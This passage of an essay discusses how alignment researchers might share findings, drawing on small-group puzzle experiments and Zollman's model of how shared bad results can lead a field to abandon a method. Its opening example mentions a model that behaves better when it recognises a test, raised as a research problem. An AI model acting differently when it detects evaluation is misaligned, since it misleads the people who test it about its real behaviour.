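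There is also a strong case for open sharing. Suppose one company notices that its model behaves better when it recognises a test, and another discovers which step in training causes this. Neither can solve the problem without the other's finding. Information was divided in the same way in the five-person puzzles of the 1950s, and nobody could have solved them without contact. Newcomers also must learn difficult skills, such as training a large model without making an error that invalidates the results. The image-editing and knot-tying experiments suggest that restricting contact might harm a field's newest members most.

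Separation alone isn't enough either, since players in the remedy game who had followed the same line of remedies gained nothing from meeting. Researchers who stop talking to one another might have little new to exchange afterwards if they have read the same papers, had the same mentors and applied to the same funders.

For alignment research, it is probably most sensible to share facts and methods immediately but give people time to form their own opinions about which approach is best. Shore and colleagues proposed something similar after the terrorist-plot experiment, but nobody has tested it. It would also be hard to carry out, because others can guess what a researcher believes from the experiments they choose to run and publish.

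Publishing failed experiments saves others from repeating the same work, and the oil-field players may have benefited from seeing where their contacts had done poorly. But in Zollman's model, shared bad results can lead everyone to give up the better method. A team could reduce this risk by reporting how large its test was and what it did not try. A funder could also pay a second team to continue for a while after the first disappointing result, so that the field doesn't abandon the approach because of one unlucky experiment.
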